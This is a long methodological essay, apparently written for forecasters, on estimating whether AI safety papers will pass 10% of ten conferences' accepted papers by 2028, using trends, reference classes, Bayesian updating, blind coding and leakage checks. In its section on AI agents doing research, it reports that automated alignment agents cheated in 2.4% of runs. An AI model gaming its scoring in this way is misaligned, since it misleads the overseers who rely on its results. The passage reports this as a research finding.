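
Tetlock's experts may have been right about particular close calls, since a well-supported theory is a good reason to doubt some of them. The warning sign is a double standard, so a forecaster who says a funded field would have taken off but for a small accident should ask whether she would accept an equally small accident as the reason another funded field succeeded.

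The best-known remedy is to consider the opposite. In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Participants rated the study that agreed with them as better and became more extreme in their views. Telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not help. But the bias largely disappeared when the experimenters told them to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite.

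Thinking of reasons for each possible explanation can reduce hindsight bias. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave 194 neuropsychologists a patient's history and three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was supposedly correct before estimating how likely each had been. Fewer people in this group showed hindsight bias if they first had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right.

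The remedy is unreliable and can even backfire. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce hindsight bias did not, on average, show smaller effects than other studies. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker used Fischhoff's story about the Gurkhas and asked people to list either two or ten ways the war could have ended differently. Those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias, apparently because they struggled and took the difficulty as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable.

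The forecaster should therefore keep the exercise short. For the field that tripled after a foundation paid for its workshops, she could write down two ways it might have stalled despite the money and two ways it might have grown without it. For example, its founders may have nearly left for other subjects, or a government agency may already have been preparing a grant programme. She can then look for letters, applications or budgets from before 1990 about each possibility. If the agency had set money aside before the foundation acted, the field would probably have grown anyway, and she should not count this case as evidence that the foundation's money made the difference.

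## Turning the cases into a probability

The forecaster still has to decide how much her cases should change her forecast. Her template runs to 2036, so a nearer question makes a better worked example: will AI safety papers exceed 10% of accepted papers, in any year through 2028, at the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro counted in 2026? She keeps their narrow definition of safety and their rule that safety must be one of a paper's main goals.

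### The series before the stories

She should begin with the series itself. The share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. It grew by 59% in 2025, and it has to grow by about 16% a year to reach 10% in 2028.

She should look at these numbers before any history. Suppose she first read that interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped trying to explain neural networks fully and turned to more practical work. Interpretability makes up about 35% of the safety papers in the study, so she might expect the field to shrink and interpret later evidence accordingly. Someone who started with the size of recent grants would expect a boom. Neither story comes with a number, so either could justify almost any forecast. Starting with the series limits how much a story can reasonably change her forecast.

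The simplest extrapolation assumes that the share keeps growing at the same rate. It grew 13-fold in five years, or 67% a year. At that rate, it would pass 10% in 2026 and reach 30% in 2028. It would also reach 138% in 2031, and a share can't exceed 100%, so growth has to slow by then.

A logistic curve includes the slowdown. It gives the share in year *t* as *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*))), where *K* is the ceiling, *m* is the year the share reaches half the ceiling, and *r* sets how fast the share rises. The table compares several extrapolations. The curves with ceilings of 20% and 11% pass through the shares for 2020 and 2025.

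| Extrapolation | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 67% a year, the 2020–2025 average | 10.6% | 17.7% | 29.6% |
| Gains 2.4 percentage points a year, as in 2025 | 8.7% | 11.1% | 13.4% |
| Levels off at 20% | 9.1% | 12.0% | 14.6% |
| Levels off at 11% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
| Levels off where the 2023–2025 shares suggest, at 7.6% | 7.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% |

The answer depends on the ceiling, which nobody knows. If she estimates it from the last three years, the share never reaches 10%. But a curve with three unknowns fits three points exactly, which leaves no data to test it. The curve also implies about one safety paper in 2020, when there were 34. The fit suggests that growth may already be slowing, but it is weak evidence of where growth will stop.

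She will soon be able to learn more from the 2026 proceedings than from any of these curves. Silva and Oduro collected papers from 2026 but left them out because several conferences had not yet published theirs. ICLR (2026), one of the ten conferences, reports accepting 5,355 papers, 45% more than in 2025. Growth this fast makes the target harder to reach. If the ten conferences together keep growing by 39% a year, as they did in 2025, they will accept about 54,000 papers in 2028. Safety researchers would then need 5,400 of them, more than four times their total for 2025.

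The 10% threshold is also specific to this series. The share of papers that passed Silva and Oduro's first, looser screen runs 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher, so it could cross 10% sooner even if the research were the same. Roytburg and Miller's broader count can't confirm the jump in 2025, because it omits that year's papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which supplied 43% of the papers Silva and Oduro counted for 2025.

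### Choosing a reference class

The trend describes one field. A base rate describes what happened to similar fields, and it depends on which reference class the forecaster chooses.

Topics at the same conferences are the closest match because reviewers judge them in the same way and they compete for the same places. *Кнут, пряник и галлюцинации* ("Stick, carrot and hallucinations"), an account of ICLR in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives figures for two such topics. In 2023 the conference accepted 1,573 papers, of which at most 100 were directly about large language models and 95 were about reinforcement learning. Each topic had about 6% of the papers, close to AI safety's share in 2025. Three years later, language models had passed 10%, with 851 of 5,355 papers (16%), while reinforcement learning was still below it, with 424 (8%).

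Two topics are too few for a base rate, and a newspaper picks topics because they are popular. A broader sample includes more failures. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) tracks the 25 largest topics at each of five conferences. Language models climbed steeply from 2023 and overtook the old leaders at three of the conferences. At CVPR, a computer vision conference, 3D object detection and neural radiance fields (a way of building 3D scenes from photographs) peaked around 2023 and then declined. Many established topics kept publishing large numbers of papers while their shares fell, so a field can prosper and still miss a target like hers.

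*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares topics by dividing the number of papers on each from 2022–2024 by the number from 2019–2021. Language models scored 2.39. The five topics that shrank most included fairness theory, which is close to AI safety. By Silva and Oduro's figures, AI safety grew from 160 papers in 2020–2022 to 2,022 in 2023–2025, which gives a score of 12.6 for periods one year later. The score is high partly because the field started so small. Still, few ordinary topics may be comparable to a field that has grown this fast.

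The forecaster could also compare AI safety with whole scientific fields. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* (2021) used 1.5 million preprints from 175 fields and found that fields consistently rise and then fall. The pattern follows a Gumbel curve, which climbs steeply, peaks and then declines more slowly. One number sets the date of the peak, and another sets how long the rise and fall take. A Gumbel curve that passes through the shares for 2023 to 2025 peaks at about 7% in 2026 and drops to 5% by 2028. That calculation has the same weakness as the logistic curve through three points. The 175 fields also rose and fell on very different timescales, so she can't tell from the usual shape whether the peak will come in 2026 or 2040.

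These classes imply different probabilities, so she could get the answer she wants by choosing a class after seeing its result. She should define the class using facts available in 2025 and the quantity she is forecasting. A good class would be every topic at these conferences that rose from below 2% to between 5% and 8% within three years. She could then count how many passed 10% in the next three years. The proceedings contain the data she needs, although labelling the papers would take some work. Until she has that count, she should report the probability implied by each of several classes rather than a single average.

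She can derive one constraint without labelling any papers. If each paper has a single main topic, at most nine topics can each exceed 10% of the papers at the same time, so most topics never will.

### Adding the case studies

The forecaster now uses her histories of funded fields to compare the claim that about 80% of young fields with funding keep growing with a rival that puts the figure at 40%. All the probabilities in this calculation are illustrative, and she would have to defend her own. Because so many topics peak and decline, she gives the claim an initial 30% chance of being true. She thinks the share of safety papers has a 70% chance of passing 10% by 2028 if the claim is true, and a 40% chance otherwise. Her forecast before looking at any case is therefore 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%, or 49%.

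She updates the claim's probability by converting it to odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. If she drew five funded fields at random and all five grew, the ratio is 32, as in the earlier calculation, and the odds rise to 13.7, a probability of 93%. If she looked at eight fields and her readers know only that at least five grew, the ratio is 5.4 and the probability rises to 70%.

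The starting probability matters as much as the ratio. If she had given the claim only a 5% chance, the same ratio of 5.4 would have raised it to just 22%. This is another reason to settle the base rate before reading the cases, since someone who has already read five success stories will find it hard to say how likely the claim seemed without them.

Both ratios depend on her having read every case correctly, which the construction and interpretation biases make unlikely. An account of phrenology that stops in 1828, for example, makes a failed field look like a growing one. Suppose she records half of all stalled fields as having grown. If the claim is true, 80% of fields grew and she misreads half of the remaining 20%, so 90% look like successes. If the rival is true, 40% grew and she misreads half of the other 60%, so 70% look like successes. Each apparent success now multiplies the odds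 by 90/70, or 1.29, instead of doubling them. Five apparent successes multiply the odds by only 3.5, which brings the claim's probability to 60%.

Misreading and selection can also occur together. If she looked at eight fields, the chance that at least five appear to have grown is 99.5% if the claim is true and 80.6% if its rival is true. The ratio of 1.2 raises the claim's probability from 30% to 35%.

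| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the claim | Forecast for 10% by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases | – | 30% | 49% |
| Five random fields, all read correctly | 32 | 93% | 68% |
| At least five of eight, all read correctly | 5.4 | 70% | 61% |
| Five random fields, half of misfits misread | 3.5 | 60% | 58% |
| At least five of eight, half of misfits misread | 1.2 | 35% | 50% |

On the naive reading, five success stories add 19 percentage points to the forecast. After both corrections they add about one.

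Her forecast of 49% reflects the weight she gives to the levelling curves and to topics that stalled, though it may look low for a share that needs to grow by only 16% a year. Someone who trusted the recent trend more might replace her 70% and 40% with 85% and 65%. That forecast would start at 71% and rise to 84% on the naive reading of the cases, or to 72% on the corrected one. The two forecasts differ by more than 20 points because the forecasters read the trend differently, and the corrected cases barely change either forecast.

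Her cases could not have moved the forecast far. Even if she became certain that the claim was true, her forecast would only reach 70%, because a funded field can keep growing and still fall short of this threshold. Before spending months on archives, she should check the gap between her two conditional forecasts. If it is narrow, she would do better to spend the time studying the trend.

The calculation does show that accounts of stalled fields are worth looking for. When people misread failures as successes but not the reverse, the misreading doesn't weaken these accounts as evidence. They turn up 10% of the time under the claim and 30% under its rival, so each one still divides the claim's odds by three. She would need more than four apparent successes to offset one documented failure.

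She can estimate the rate of misreading instead of guessing it. She could take a handful of fields that her sources describe as growing and check membership lists, grant files or counts of papers from ten years after each story ends. If two out of eight had stalled, she would have a rough figure to use in the calculation.

### When cases share a source

Multiplying ratios in this way treats each case as independent, but histories often share an author or an archive as well as a cause.

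Suppose one historian wrote all five accounts, with a 50% chance that she describes every field as a success and a 50% chance that she describes every field accurately. On average she still misreads half of the stalled fields, as before, but her errors now occur together. Under the claim, the chance of five success stories is ½ + ½ × 0.8⁵, or 66%. Under the rival, it is ½ + ½ × 0.4⁵, or 51%. The ratio is 1.3, compared with 3.5 when the errors were independent, and the probability of the claim rises only to 36%.

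More accounts by the same historian would hardly help. Even if she reported a hundred successes, the most likely explanation would be that she writes favorably about everything. A single account by an unconnected writer could be stronger evidence than all of hers, especially if that writer had no reason to admire the field.

Cases can also share a cause. According to *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), research on reasoning, on long documents and on aligning models with people's preferences grew exponentially, and each topic passed 200 papers a year by 2025. If a forecaster cites these as three young topics that took off, they should count for less than three independent cases, because all three are about large language models, and the success of those models probably explains much of the growth in each.

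A rough correction is to group the cases by source and by cause, then count each group once. If five correctly read fields fall into two groups, the likelihood ratio is about 2², or 4, and the claim's probability is 63% instead of 93%. This method overcorrects if the cases in a group are only loosely connected, but it is easy to apply and hard to manipulate if the analyst forms the groups before learning which fields grew.

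Her trend and her reference classes overlap too. A paper on training language models to refuse harmful requests may count towards AI safety in Silva and Oduro's series and towards language models in Kommersant's figures. If she raised her forecast once for the rise of safety papers and again for the rise of language models, she would count some of the same papers twice.

### If AI agents do the research

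All her histories describe research that people did, at the speed at which people learn and work. A foundation paid for fellowships, the fellows trained for several years, and the papers followed. By 2028 AI agents may do much of the work, and the histories would then describe a different process from the one being forecast.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best evidence that this could happen in AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Five agents worked in parallel on each problem. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and trained the model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on several tests, and the agent kept trying for up to 48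 hours.

On each test, the score was the share of the model's original shortfall from perfect performance that the new method removed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so they couldn't succeed by improving the model on only one test. For all ten problems, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

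Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method did better on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which favours the agents because some scores were high by luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of runs, which the experimenters detected and excluded. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results. The costs are more informative for a forecast about growth, at about $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a researcher.

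A funder in 2028 might therefore buy results within days, without paying for years of training. The history of fellowships would then be weak evidence of how quickly funding produces papers.

But her forecast is about the share of safety papers, which stays the same if agents double the output of every topic. It rises only if agents help safety research more than they help the rest of machine learning. Agents can automatically test much of the published safety work, including attacks on models and alignment training, which together make up 38% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study. They can also do this for much other machine learning work, where researchers have competed on standard tests for decades.

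Other parts of safety research are harder to automate because nobody can check the answer quickly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge which of two research proposals is better. Safety researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing.

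A commenter on a forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. That is a fair criticism of the test as a measure of careful judgement, but it applies to both groups, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse.

Two other tests showed similar weaknesses outside safety research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

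*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents, which could read literature only up to 2025, with the papers the same research communities published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions a community was working on than at turning them into concrete approaches. If that pattern holds in AI safety, agents may spread their effort across topics much as people do, which would keep each topic's share of the research fairly stable.

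These results all come from models available in 2026, but the forecast runs to 2028, so the forecaster shouldn't assume that weak research judgement will last. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap.

Peer review could slow publication even if research speeds up. ICLR 2026 needed 76,139 reviews from 18,054 people. Its organisers ran two detectors to find reviews written entirely by AI, and personally checked every reference that their software flagged as possibly invented. If AI agents multiply the number of submissions, conferences may have to limit them or change how they select papers. Past acceptance data would then be a poor guide to what they accept.

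She can include this doubt in the forecast by estimating the chance that the old relationships still hold, say 60%. If she has no view about what happens when they don't, she can use her starting figure of 49% for that case. The naive forecast of 68% then drops to about 60%, and the corrected one stays at 50%. But the starting figure also rests on a trend from human-paced research. If those relationships fail in a world of AI researchers, and the chance of passing 10% could then be anywhere from 20% to 80%, her overall forecast could be anywhere from 38% to 62%, so her doubts about transfer affect it far more than her five cases do.

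She can narrow this range by breaking the history into steps and asking which ones still need people. The funding step has changed, because money that used to buy people's time can now buy computing as well. Reviewers still decide what a conference accepts, so evidence about how quickly conferences have taken up new topics may transfer better than evidence about fellowships.

### When a few cases are enough

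Some defenders of case studies would reject most of this arithmetic. They think a few cases can support a conclusion without any counting if someone understands how each one worked.

Adrian Currie argues for this in the Extinct post on palaeontology. He accepts that one case is a poor sample of something as varied as science, and compares the problem to explaining a unique animal. *Thylacosmilus atrox*, an extinct South American predator, had sabre teeth and a surprisingly weak bite. No other animal combined its features, so palaeontologists had no sample to generalise from and used several imperfect comparisons instead. Older sabre-toothed animals helped explain what the teeth were for, and ordinary cats provided a contrast. Bears suggested how a body can adapt to weak jaw muscles, and marmosets how it can cope with a very wide gape. Together, these supported the conclusion that the animal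 drove its teeth in mainly with its neck muscles.

Currie proposes building models of scientific episodes in the same way. This suits a forecaster better than most philosophers, because a forecaster also wants to understand a single case. The cases she uses don't have to resemble AI safety as a whole. She might use language models at ICLR to judge how fast a topic's share can rise, bioethics to see what funded posts do for a field, and neural networks in the 1960s to see what happens when leading groups move to other work.

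The philosopher Edouard Machery objected that palaeontologists can rely on established theories such as biomechanics, while historians of science have nothing comparable. Currie replied that such theories are only part of the evidence and need adjusting to each animal. He added that historians may have overlooked useful generalisations because they were looking for grander ones. His reply is reasonable, but a forecaster can still model some influences on a field better than others. She can work out fairly reliably how a growing conference affects a topic's share, but nobody has an equally good theory of how a field reacts when its best-known group leaves.

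Political scientists have a more formal method for single cases, Bayesian process tracing. They list rival explanations of an outcome, then estimate how probable each piece of evidence would be under each explanation. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a foundation's money was decisive for a field and that the field would have grown anyway. In an archive, she finds a letter from the founders saying they will leave unless the grant arrives. She judges that such a letter would survive 30% of the time if the money was decisive and 3% of the time if it wasn't. Finding the letter is therefore 10 times as likely if the money was decisive, which raises the probability that it was from 50% to 91%. If she searches and finds no letter, the probability falls only to 42%, because such a letter would probably be missing in either case.

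Other evidence can rule out an explanation but only mildly support it. If the money was decisive, it must have arrived before the growth, so the explanation fails if the money came afterwards. If the money did come first, that supports the explanation only mildly, because half of all grants might arrive first by coincidence.

So one case can provide strong evidence without any counting, as long as the question is what caused that outcome. The method depends on having listed the right rival explanations, because a ratio compares only those on the list. It also depends on the figures of 30% and 3%. A historian who has read the papers of many foundations can estimate them sensibly, but she is then relying on other cases.

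Applying the conclusion to another field also assumes that the same mechanism operates there. Currie notes that a small sample is enough when the members of a class are alike. A heated mirror distorts starlight in the same way at every eclipse, so astronomers who understand one such mirror can predict how the next will behave. Funded fields vary much more. A well-understood case shows that a mechanism exists and the conditions it needs, but the forecaster still has to check whether AI safety meets them.

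She can try this on the growth of AI safety. Funders may have enlarged the research programme the field began with, or chatbots may have given researchers a new object to study. Silva and Oduro's categories help to separate these explanations. Agent foundations, the most theoretical part of the field and close to what MIRI worked on, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 (6 of 34) to 0.6% in 2025 (about 8 of 1,282). Over the same years, the share of papers on attacking, constraining and testing models rose from 18% to 60%.

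This favours the chatbot explanation. It doesn't rule out money, because funders may also have moved to the new topics, and theorists often publish outside these conferences. But it is enough to change which cases she compares AI safety with. If the field grows because language models do, other topics that depend on language models are better evidence about 2028 than bioethics and geriatrics, and she should take her base rate from those topics.

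## Testing the method and the forecast

A lesson drawn from careful histories can still be useless for prediction, so the forecaster has to test it on episodes other than those it came from, or on events that have not happened yet. The Virginia project, the largest organised attempt to test such lessons on past episodes, covered 32 claims about how science changes.

### Scrutinizing Science

In *Behind the CV*, a memoir of her husband Larry, Rachel Laudan (2026) recalls that the project grew out of his doubts about his own field. He had proposed a theory of scientific change, as Kuhn and Lakatos had before him, and he worried that all these theories rested on a handful of case studies. He and seven others set out to list the theories' claims and then test them.

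Laudan, Donovan and colleagues, in *Mudança científica*, the Portuguese version of the project's 1986 plan, complain that the inventor of a theory usually supplied the evidence for it. The cases mostly came from five or six favourite revolutions, and writers rarely asked whether a rival theory fitted the cases equally well. In many supposed tests, writers took a theory for granted and used it to describe an episode.

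The group decided to test separate claims rather than whole theories, because some episode will contradict some part of any large theory and nobody can say exactly what the whole theory predicts. The group read the main authors and wrote down every claim about how science works, including unstated claims the authors were committed to. If a passage had two plausible readings, the group kept both.

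They then reworded the claims so that people outside each school could understand and compare them. Kuhn's "paradigms", Lakatos's "research programmes" and Laudan's "research traditions" all became "guiding assumptions", large, long-lived sets of ideas that direct research. The group also turned statements about how scientists should proceed into statements about how they do proceed. They thought this was fair because the theorists believed that science is mostly rational, and so mostly follows the methods they recommended. A historian can then look for an episode that contradicts, for example, the claim that scientists never abandon their guiding assumptions until they have a replacement.

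The exercise showed that the theorists agreed on 17 points, most of which nobody had seriously tested. For example, they agreed that scientists rarely give up guiding assumptions just because predictions fail.

*Scrutinizing Science* (Donovan and Laudan, 1988) contains 16 case studies, ranging from Galileo's defence of Copernicus to plate tectonics and the unification of two fundamental forces. Its editors concluded that guiding assumptions exist and matter in the physical sciences. But they found little support for the ideas that new predictions are especially important or that failed predictions hardly matter. This went against a point on which the theorists had agreed.

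### Why critics were not convinced

The editors had improved the claims much more than the choice of cases. Rachel Laudan writes that they invited anyone knowledgeable to explain whether the case that person knew best supported one of the claims. This brought in expertise, but people tend to know famous episodes best, so the sample could easily be unrepresentative. Perry (2022), in *Laudan, Laudan, Donovan, Ch 1 of Scrutinizing Science*, points out that all the cases came from the physical sciences and that each had only one author. That author knew the claim and how the episode ended, and nobody checked whether a second historian would reach the same verdict.

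There were also too few cases for each claim. Going by the chapter titles, five cases dealt with how scientists appraise theories, four with what makes guiding assumptions acceptable, and only one with relations between theories. Even if five randomly chosen episodes all fitted a claim, a standard 95% interval for the share of all episodes that fit would run from about 57% to 100%.

Hull argues in *Testing Philosophical Claims about Science* that case studies cannot confirm a general claim, and that they rarely refute one in practice because a defender can nearly always object to how someone chose or described the case. James Cushing compared some of the project's claims with recent theoretical physics and concluded that this kind of testing may be largely inconclusive. The philosopher Thomas Nickles, whose objections Perry summarises, doubted that there was much to find, since powerful research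 methods nearly always depend on the subject and the circumstances.

The editors defended case studies partly by ruling out the alternatives. They wrote that experiments were impossible because nobody can control past events. McAllister answers that researchers can compare many cases without controlling events, and Hull's study of scientists' ages did so.

These criticisms weaken the project's findings but not its method of rewording claims, which the forecaster can copy. Her template similarly rewords the claim that funded fields grow. She can also avoid the project's main faults by using more cases and hiding each case's outcome from the people who classify it.

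### Blind coding

Muehlhauser already knew that cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had stalled when he suggested that early publicity might be the reason. In blind coding, the people who classify each episode know neither the claim nor the outcome. To test his idea this way, the forecaster could proceed as follows:

1. She writes a rule, such as "Answer yes if advocates published a popular book about the field before its twentieth technical paper."
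2. An assistant who has not heard the claim prepares a file on the first ten years of each field, leaving out later judgements and disguising names where possible.
3. Two coders classify every file without consulting each other.
4. She measures how well they agree. Only then does she add the outcomes, which other people have coded without seeing the files.

The rule about the twentieth paper is crude, but Hull thinks philosophers worry too much about crudeness. He gives the example of biologists who wanted to know whether dinosaurs were warm-blooded. Among living animals, there is about one warm-blooded predator for every 50 prey, compared with one cold-blooded predator for every five. The difference is so large that even a patchy fossil record might be enough to settle the question. The forecaster should likewise look for features that differ a lot between fields, because a crude rule will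 miss small differences.

Suppose the coders classify 40 fields:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: yes** | 12 | 6 |
| **First coder: no** | 4 | 18 |

They agree on 30 of the 40, or 75%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. The first coder says yes to 45% of the fields and the second to 40%. If their answers were unrelated, they would both say yes 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of the time and both say no 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of the time, for a total of 51%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that they achieved:

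κ = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) = 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. On a widely used scale by Richard Landis and Gary Koch, 0.49 is "moderate", though they admitted their divisions were arbitrary. Here the coders disagree about a quarter of the fields, which is enough to hide a real difference between fields that grew and fields that stalled. She should read the ten disagreements, clarify the rule, and try it on new files.

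Raw agreement can be very misleading when a feature is rare. If two coders each say yes to two of 40 fields but never choose the same one, they still agree on 36 fields, or 90%, even though kappa is slightly below zero.

If each file takes two hours to prepare and two coders each spend half an hour on it, 40 fields take 120 hours. The main risk is that coders recognise a field. Anyone who has read about AI will identify the perceptron from a description of its sensors and adjustable weights. The researcher should ask the coders afterwards which fields they recognised and check whether the result holds without those fields. A high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right, because two people with the same preconceptions can make the same mistake.

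### Held-out tests

Blind coding keeps the outcome from influencing how people describe a case, but it does not stop the forecaster from trying many features and keeping one that happens to fit. Suppose she has 20 fields, half of which grew, and tries 20 features that are unrelated to each other and to growth. If she lets a feature count either for or against growth, each has about a 4% chance of matching the outcomes in at least 15 fields. The chance that at least one of the 20 will do so is about 57%, so she would probably find a rule that looks impressive but only fits by chance.

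In a held-out test, a researcher sets some fields aside before looking for a rule. She works out the rule on the remaining fields, writes it down, and scores it once on the fields she set aside. If half of those fields grew, a useless rule will be right about half the time. Because she wants to predict the future, dividing the fields by date is better than dividing them at random. She could develop the rule on fields that began before 1970 and test it on later ones, which would also show whether an old lesson still applies.

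A researcher can't use the fields she holds out for testing to develop her rule. With 20 fields held out, a rule that is right three-quarters of the time has a 62% chance of getting at least 15 right, while someone guessing has a 2% chance. With five held out, someone guessing has a 19% chance of getting at least four right, so a good score would be weak evidence for the rule. A set as small as Muehlhauser's eight fields is useful for suggesting a rule but too small to divide into fields for developing it and fields for testing it.

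A researcher who tests a forecasting rule on held-out fields should always compare it with a simple alternative. If 14 of the 20 held-out fields grew, someone who predicted growth every time would get 14 right, so a rule that gets 15 right adds almost nothing. If the rule is much less accurate on the held-out fields than on the fields used to develop it, she probably fitted it to accidents of the first group. If she then changes the rule, she needs new fields to test it fairly. Where possible, the histories of the two groups should also come from different historians, since a rule may otherwise succeed by predicting how one historian writes.

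Scholl and Räz compare testing a thesis on "hard cases", which are chosen because they challenge it, to testing a self-driving car in Beijing, because a car that copes there can probably manage in Zurich. Their example is Peter Mitchell's theory of how cells make ATP, the molecule that powers most of their processes. The theory was so original that any simple account of discovery seemed unlikely to explain it, yet Scholl and a colleague found that ordinary strategies for generating hypotheses could explain how Mitchell reached it. Hard cases are a good way to find out how far a thesis extends, but the forecaster can't use them to estimate how often her rule will be right, because she would be choosing them for being unusual.

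### Forecasting from documents of the time

The most realistic test is to forecast a field's past development using only what people had written at the time. The forecaster picks a date, and an assistant collects papers, budgets, letters and reviews written before it. Someone who does not know what happened afterwards reads them and estimates the probability that the field will double its share of papers within ten years. For example, a file on neural networks that ends in 1965 would include Rosenblatt's list of unsolved problems but not Minsky and Papert's book.

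The reader has to be ignorant of the outcome, since Fischhoff found in experiments that people can't set aside what they know just by trying. Obscure fields are therefore more suitable than famous ones. But they rarely have published collections of documents, so each file may take weeks in an archive to put together.

The assistant can give away the answer by choosing documents that seem important in hindsight. Fixing a selection rule in advance helps, such as taking every surviving document from a foundation's file up to the chosen date. The forecaster can check for this problem by showing a few people only the list of documents. If they can guess better than chance which fields grew, the selection is revealing the outcome. If readers are right about nearly every field, that is also a warning sign, because somebody probably recognised the fields.

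### Language models trained on the past

Language models could make this kind of test much easier, because a model trained only on old documents hasn't been exposed to what happened next. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) describes several such models. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text published before 1930. Its developers scanned the pages with conventional text-recognition software, because newer AI tools can insert modern facts into old text.

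Yakura and colleagues warn that telling a current model to answer as if the year were 1929 doesn't reliably remove its knowledge of later events, especially when those events are only indirectly related to the question. For example, a current model asked about the prospects of a small field in 1929 might not mention the field's later success but still assign that success an unusually high probability.

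Yakura and colleagues had 240 people interact with either Talkie or a modern model, and found that talking to Talkie reduced people's tendency to think that the past was more moral than the present. They did not test forecasting, but their conditions for a valid experiment apply to it too. The date limit has to hold for the finished system, not only for its original training text, because developers usually train a model further to make it answer questions, and modern material can enter at that stage. They also note that no available modern model differs from a historical one only in its date limit. Talkie is smaller than the best current models and worse at keeping track of long conversations, so if it forecast badly, a researcher couldn't tell whether the future had been unpredictable or the model was too weak.

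Talkie's training text also has gaps, because it consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. It will rarely include a rejected grant application or a letter from a discouraged researcher, so it best covers fields that got into print. The same selection bias affects the forecaster's own reading, and keeping out later documents doesn't correct it. The 1930 limit also excludes most of the funded fields she cares about, though she could test Talkie on fields that were young in the 1920s.

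### Errors in labelling

Models can also classify old documents, which would let her code thousands of fields instead of 40. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, show how this can go wrong even when a model is usually right. They used a model to predict the sex of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920 from their names, then compared men's and women's incomes. The model was right 81% of the time, but it labelled about a third of the women as men, which made the income gap look smaller than it was. Women's incomes were typically about 56% below men's, but the model's labels put the gap at about 51%.

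The errors tend to be worse for older documents, because models learn mostly from modern text and interpret older writing using modern ideas. This can distort comparisons between periods. If a model often misses signs of decline in reports from the 1920s but detects them in reports from the 1990s, fields will seem to have become more likely to stall.

Johansen and colleagues recommend a correction that needs experts to label only a random sample of cases. In the simplest version, the researcher averages the model's predictions for the unchecked cases, then subtracts the model's average error on the checked ones. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 research fields as growing or stalled, and the researcher checks a random 100 of them by hand. Among those 100, the model labelled 16 stalled fields as growing and two growing fields as stalled, so it overstated growth by 14 percentage points. If it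 classified 70% of the other 900 as growing, the corrected estimate is 56%. The margin of error is about 8 points either way, compared with about 10 if the researcher had used only the 100 checked fields.

In the Stockholm example, a related correction based on 326 people brought the estimated gap very close to the true one, and the estimate was more precise than one from those 326 people alone. The correction works however inaccurate the model is, though a poor model adds little precision. It fails if the researcher picks the sample for convenience. A forecaster who checks only fields with good published histories may miss the model's errors on other fields. Her own labels also have to be right, so she should code the sample blind and measure agreement as before.

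### Leaked outcomes

Researchers often evaluate AI forecasters by backtesting, which means asking them about past events that their training data should not cover. In a 2025 paper, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Daniel Paleka and colleagues describe how the outcomes can leak into these tests. A search tool limited to pages from before a certain date may return a page that someone updated later. Even if none of the pages has been updated, the search engine may rank them using what people have since found important.

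The choice of questions can leak answers too. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on the question "Will this happen by 2040?" and already knows the answer. That answer must be yes, because nobody could know before 2040 that it was no. A model could score well by noticing this, without knowing anything about the subject.

The forecaster's own question is whether safety papers will pass 10% by 2028. If the share passes 10% in 2027, a tester could use the question straight away, but otherwise the tester has to wait for the 2028 proceedings. A set of similar questions compiled before all their deadlines had passed would therefore contain too many fields that grew. To avoid this, the tester should include only questions whose deadline has passed, whatever the answer.

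### Scoring real forecasts

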